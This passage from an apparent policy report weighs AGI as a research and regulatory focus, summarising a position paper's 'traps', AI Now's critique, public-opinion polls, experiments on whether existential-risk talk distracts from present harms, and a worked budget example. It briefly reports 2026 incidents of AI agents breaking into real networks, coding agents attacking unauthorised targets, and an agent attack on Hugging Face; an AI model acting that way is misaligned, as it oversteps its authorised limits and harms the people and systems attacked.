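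That remedy also has weaknesses. A developer might avoid the lower threshold by adding enough ordinary text that biological sequences no longer made up most of the training data. The threshold would also treat a model of crop genes the same as a model of human viruses. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by instead applying the threshold to any model whose training data includes a substantial number of viruses that infect people. As with compute, a developer would know this before training began.

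## Effects on research agendas and public attention

Besides affecting regulation, the choice of focus influences which projects researchers pursue, what investors fund and which dangers voters hear about. Critics object most to a focus on AGI, because many companies and researchers treat AGI as the goal of the whole field.

### AGI as the goal of research

Sixteen researchers from universities, companies and non-profit groups made the fullest case against this goal in a 2025 position paper. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* describes six problems, which it calls traps. AI research would have all of them without AGI, but the paper argues that AGI makes each one worse:

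- *Illusion of consensus.* People use the same word and assume that they share an aim, when they want different things.
- *Bad science.* No experiment can refute a vague claim. Researchers may build a tool that works and present it as evidence for a theory of intelligence, or explore some data and later describe what they found as if they had predicted it.
- *Presumed neutrality.* Deciding which abilities count as intelligence involves political and ethical values, but researchers often treat it as a purely technical matter. The paper gives universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's measure, as an example.
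- *Goal lottery.* Luck or money can make a goal popular whatever its merits. Top benchmark scores bring researchers funding and prestige even if the benchmark has little to do with practical use.
- *Generality debt.* Developers put off deciding what a system is for because a general system will supposedly do everything. The paper counts eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning.
- *Exclusion.* The people a technology will affect, and experts in the fields it is supposed to transform, have little say in its goals. Most universities also cannot afford the computing power that work on AGI now requires.

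Generality debt makes it harder to test products for safety. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, but they cannot list those conditions for a product meant to do anything anywhere.

The paper supports its case with arguments and examples, but it doesn't measure whether researchers who aim at AGI do worse science than those who don't. Researchers also chase high scores on tests of a single skill. The complaint about neutrality fits some definitions better than others. It fits Chollet's less well, for instance, because his formula explicitly includes how much the evaluator values each task.

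The paper recommends three remedies: specificity, pluralism and inclusion. Specificity means stating exactly what a project should achieve, so that others can judge whether it is worth doing and whether it worked. Pluralism means pursuing many goals by many methods, and dividing computing power more evenly among them. Inclusion means giving users, affected communities, workers who label data and experts from other disciplines a say in choosing the goals.

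History gives some support to pluralism. For decades, most researchers neglected the neural networks on which today's AI is based, while companies invested heavily in "expert systems", programs that followed hand-written rules. If every laboratory had neglected neural networks, nobody would have been ready to show that this was a mistake.

The paper argues that a better definition would not fix the problems with AGI as a goal, though it accepts that the grid of levels from Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind reduced some of the confusion and that further improvements may be possible. First, people usually want AGI as a goal because it gives the field a single unifying vision, which conflicts with pluralism. Second, the term has a cultural significance that no definition can remove, so interested parties will go on attaching utopias and catastrophes to it. Third, if the field does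 need one overall goal, the paper would prefer supporting and benefiting people.

The goal of benefiting people is at least as vague as AGI. A company could describe almost any product as benefiting people, and researchers would disagree about the benefits as much as they now disagree about intelligence.

### The case for a shared goal

Defenders of AGI can reply that sharing a goal has helped researchers do a great deal of productive work. Researchers who wanted one system to do many things built the language models that people now use for a broad range of work. The ARC benchmarks, which were designed to measure progress towards AGI, exposed a weakness that other tests had missed. The position paper cautions that publicity about scores, even on ARC, encourages developers to chase them.

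Ambitious shared goals can also fail. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, cites the Strategic Computing Initiative, a US government programme that spent a billion dollars in the 1980s pursuing broad advances in AI and did not achieve its aims. Two examples are too few to show whether shared goals usually help, but they show that ambition and money do not guarantee success.

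Safety researchers have a more specific reason to study general systems. A method that keeps a general agent within its authorised limits might work whether a company uses the model to write code, run an office or trade shares. The incidents of 2026 all involved general models, so such a method could have been useful immediately. It would do little to reduce the risks from a model trained only on genetic sequences.

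This is a good argument for studying general models, but researchers can study them without adopting AGI as a goal. For example, a researcher can aim to reduce how often coding agents attack unauthorised targets, which fully meets the position paper's call for specific goals.

*Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) cites a survey of 475 AI researchers by their professional association, in which 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. In the same survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Those forecasts predate the models of 2026, so they are weak evidence about how close AGI is now. The preference doesn't depend on the forecast, since someone who expects AGI soon has even more reason to care about risks.

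### AGI in public debate

AI Now's main complaint is political. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because almost any harm or expense looks acceptable if the result will be a machine that solves nearly every problem. Its example is former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who, by its account, dismissed AI's effect on the climate on the grounds that people are not organised to solve climate change anyway. On this reasoning, the world should build more data centres and hope that AGI finds the answer.

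AI Now thinks the promise of AGI also helps companies attract investment and gives governments an excuse not to deal with AI's present effects. In its view, the promise makes technical experts look like authorities on nursing or teaching, and makes workers look like people who will undergo change rather than people who could help plan it. AI Now believes warnings of extinction have a similar effect because they also portray AI as enormously powerful and encourage a race with China.

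Quotations from executives and officials show that people use AGI to defend large investments, but not that governments would have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned AGI. Part of the critique is also out of date. AI Now argued that talk of AGI concealed how shallow current models were, but by 2026 models had broken into real networks and, according to OpenAI, solved long-standing mathematical problems. These developments make it harder to attribute concern about powerful AI to marketing.

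Salvaggio, who co-wrote the position paper, thinks the term AGI is too vague to guide policy. He describes an interview in which the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, kept changing what they meant by it. They went from AI that could do basically anything a person can do at a computer, but better, to "extraordinarily capable" systems, and then to systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio says the last description would also fit calculators and automatic telephone switchboards. If the meaning of AGI can change this much in one conversation, a politician who promises to prepare for it is committing to very little.

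Other critics say that AGI is too distant. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports limited evidence that forecasters tend to place it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they are asked. If AGI always remained that far off, it would be a poor basis for setting budgets. But in AI Impacts' surveys, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023, so the forecast date has been getting closer.

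One reason to keep the term "AGI" is that journalists and legislators already have a rough idea of what it means, whereas most would lose interest in a list of ten separate abilities. A government working from such a list might also treat hacking, persuasion and biological design as unrelated problems, set up three programmes, and overlook that the same general models were improving at all of them. However, the phrase "general-purpose models" conveys this common cause just as well, and people can use it without deciding whether AGI has arrived.

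Krakovna wants people discussing catastrophic risk to say "capabilities" or "competence" instead of "intelligence", and "superhuman capabilities" instead of "superintelligence". Many people associate intelligence with consciousness or emotions, which a dangerous AI would not need. They are also more likely to associate it with mathematics than with politics, although an AI that was good at politics might be more dangerous. Critics can also dismiss any achievement as not showing "true" intelligence, which does not address concerns about what the system can do.

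Her advice suits discussions of danger, and she doesn't extend it to researchers asking whether a system really understands the world. One reader of her essay preferred several phrases, including "cognitive ability". The reader noted that "capabilities" also covers a robot arm's strength and doesn't suggest why mental capabilities so often improve together.

### Terminology and public opinion

Labels can change how people judge a system, though not always in the same direction. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) compared terms for software that makes decisions about employees. When the software evaluated people's work, participants rated an "algorithm" 0.72 points higher for fairness and 0.56 points higher for trust than "artificial intelligence". When the software assigned work, the fairness ratings were nearly equal and participants trusted the "algorithm"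 slightly less.

No similar experiment seems to have compared "AGI", "superintelligence" and a plain description of the same system. Most of the evidence on these terms comes from polls that differ in more than the term they use.

In a 2023 survey of American adults, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found a median forecast of two years for AGI but five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence, excluding respondents who thought the technology would never arrive. Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that respondents received no definitions of these terms. Specialists often use "AGI" and "human-level AI" almost interchangeably, so the three-year gap is some evidence that the public understands the terms differently than specialists do.

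People may have taken AGI to mean something less impressive, but a poll with plainer wording produced forecasts similar to the earlier ones for AGI and superintelligence. In that poll, the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 49% expected "expert-level" AI within two years and 49% expected "superhuman" AI within five. Small changes in a definition may matter less to the public than to specialists. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that Americans gave similar forecasts under two definitions of human-level AI, although a separately recruited group answered for each definition.

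Opinions about whether anyone should build such systems are even harder to compare. American adults weakly favoured building AGI in 2021 and 2023 surveys. But in a poll covered by PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, 63% agreed that regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence and 16% disagreed. The word "superintelligence" may be more frightening, but the polls also asked different questions of different people. PC Gamer told readers that the superintelligence question referred to AGI. In Britain, YouGov found that 43% of people expected human-level AI to make society worse and 26% expected it to make society better.

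Voters don't need any of these terms to support restrictions. In June 2026, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely US voters whether companies should hold off building AI "smarter than humans" until they could show they could control it, and 82% agreed. For the most powerful systems, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch. People tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, so these figures may overstate how strongly voters feel.

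In the same poll, 63% chose a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's when the only other choice was no regulation, but only 21% chose it when the other choice was mandatory safety standards. A campaigner could truthfully report either number, and the two would give very different impressions of what the public wants.

### Whether future dangers distract from present ones

In June 2023, after a series of public warnings about extinction, the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied by asking why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes a fairly direct connection, arguing that the political and social harms of existing AI could make other threats to humanity worse, even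 if nobody ever builds AGI.

The distraction claim is causal, so researchers can test it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI might do.

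| Rating after reading about existential risk, compared with the control group | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it occurred (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

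The capability figures above come from the first study, and the likelihood and impact figures come from the second. "Not significant" means that the effect could easily be due to chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. The only result that suggests distraction is the 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate harms. It narrowly missed significance, and the larger third study did not replicate it. Participants in every group still rated AI as more likely and more able to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

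This is good evidence against a large effect on individuals, at least from reading a few headlines once. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, and much weaker about institutions. A survey respondent can give both dangers a high rating, but a parliamentary committee that spends a day on extinction can't spend the same day on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

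The evidence on institutions is mixed. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with catastrophic dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said other international processes were already handling bias and misinformation. President Biden's executive order, issued days earlier, covered bias, privacy and job losses as well as the most powerful models.

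Groups that work on present harms did not obviously lose money either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after that spring's warnings about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. But nobody knows what these funders would have given without the warnings, and grants made in 2023 are weak evidence about funding in 2026. Tracking the budgets of funders, newsrooms and regulators over several years would be a better test.

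Warnings about extinction may not attract much public attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite open letters and summits. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and those about existential risk came last. Because the format forces people to choose, it tests competition for attention more directly than separate ratings do, and here messages about present harms ranked above those about existential risk. The result still depends on the wording,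 since each theme had only three messages and one unpopular message lowered the overall score for mental health. The researchers work for campaign, communications and policy groups and wanted to find messages that would mobilise people.

That test also took place before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, an attack that gave campaigners a real event to describe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held in July and August 2026. A message worked with both conservatives and liberals when it began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described the Hugging Face attack, and then turned to future catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to measure public opinion, but these suggest that discussing present harms can help people take future ones seriously.

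### Dividing a research budget

A funder with a fixed budget has to choose which research to support, even if the public can worry about everything. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a programme that studies only disasters caused by AGI would prevent 20% of the harm from them. A mixed programme with the same budget would prevent 12% of that harm and 10% of the harm from AI with a single dangerous ability.

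Let A be the expected harm from AGI, meaning the probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do, and let S be the expected harm from single abilities. The AGI programme is better if:

0.20 × A > 0.12 × A + 0.10 × S, which simplifies to A > 1.25 × S

| Invented case | AGI disaster | Single-ability disaster | Prevented by AGI programme | Prevented by mixed programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
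| Equally damaging | 10% chance of 100 units | 20% chance of 100 units | 2.0 units | 3.2 units |
| AGI ten times as damaging | 10% chance of 1,000 units | 20% chance of 100 units | 20 units | 14 units |
| AGI ten times as damaging but unlikely | 1% chance of 1,000 units | 20% chance of 100 units | 2.0 units | 3.2 units |

If an AGI disaster would be ten times as damaging, the programmes are equally good when its probability is 2.5%. Two funders who agree about everything else could therefore choose differently if one puts the probability at 2% and the other at 3%. Someone who thinks AGI could end humanity, and who counts the loss of all future generations, will consider such a disaster far more than ten times as damaging and may favour the AGI programme even at a very low probability.

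Some research on AGI would probably also reduce harm from single abilities, since general models can hack and persuade too, but the example so far assumes that none of it does. In the first case in the table, the AGI programme would match the mixed one if it also prevented 6% of the harm from single abilities. Research on single abilities could also reduce harm from AGI, because an AI that tried to take power might need to hack or persuade. In the second case, the mixed programme would match the AGI one if work on those skills raised the share of AGI harm it prevented from 12% to 18%.

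The percentage of harm each programme prevents is the hardest figure to estimate, because no one has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of a disaster that has never happened. It also depends on what other funders already support. The first team to test specialised biological models for danger might achieve more than the fiftieth team to study AGI, even if AGI is the greater threat.
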